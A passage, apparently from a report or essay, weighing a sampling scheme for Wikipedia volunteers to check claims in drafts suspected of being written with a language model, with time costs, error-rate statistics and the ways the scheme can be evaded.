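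The first step is quick enough to apply widely. Checking five claims in each of the 110 to 200 suspect articles that English Wikipedia may receive in a day would take 37 to 67 hours, compared with 440 to 800 hours for full checks. It would also find problems that nobody had reported, whereas the four-warning rule for OKA's translators depends on someone noticing them.

The scheme is deliberately lenient toward moderate error rates, because a stricter one would catch many people who write without a model. An editor whose drafts have errors in 10% of their claims would usually pass. Volunteers could catch more of these editors by keeping a running total of failed claims. In 50 sampled claims, an editor with a 10% failure rate would have at least three failures 89% of the time, compared with 8% for an editor with a 2% rate. But a project that set its limit at three failures would hold reviewed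 drafts to a much higher standard than Wikipedia's existing biographies meet.

The volunteers would miss omissions, such as the unmentioned closure of the arts centre in Ormsley, no matter how many claims they sampled. The scheme also depends on knowing which drafts came from a model and who owns each account. An editor who reaches the third step can stop disclosing that they use a model, or register a new account and start again at the first step.
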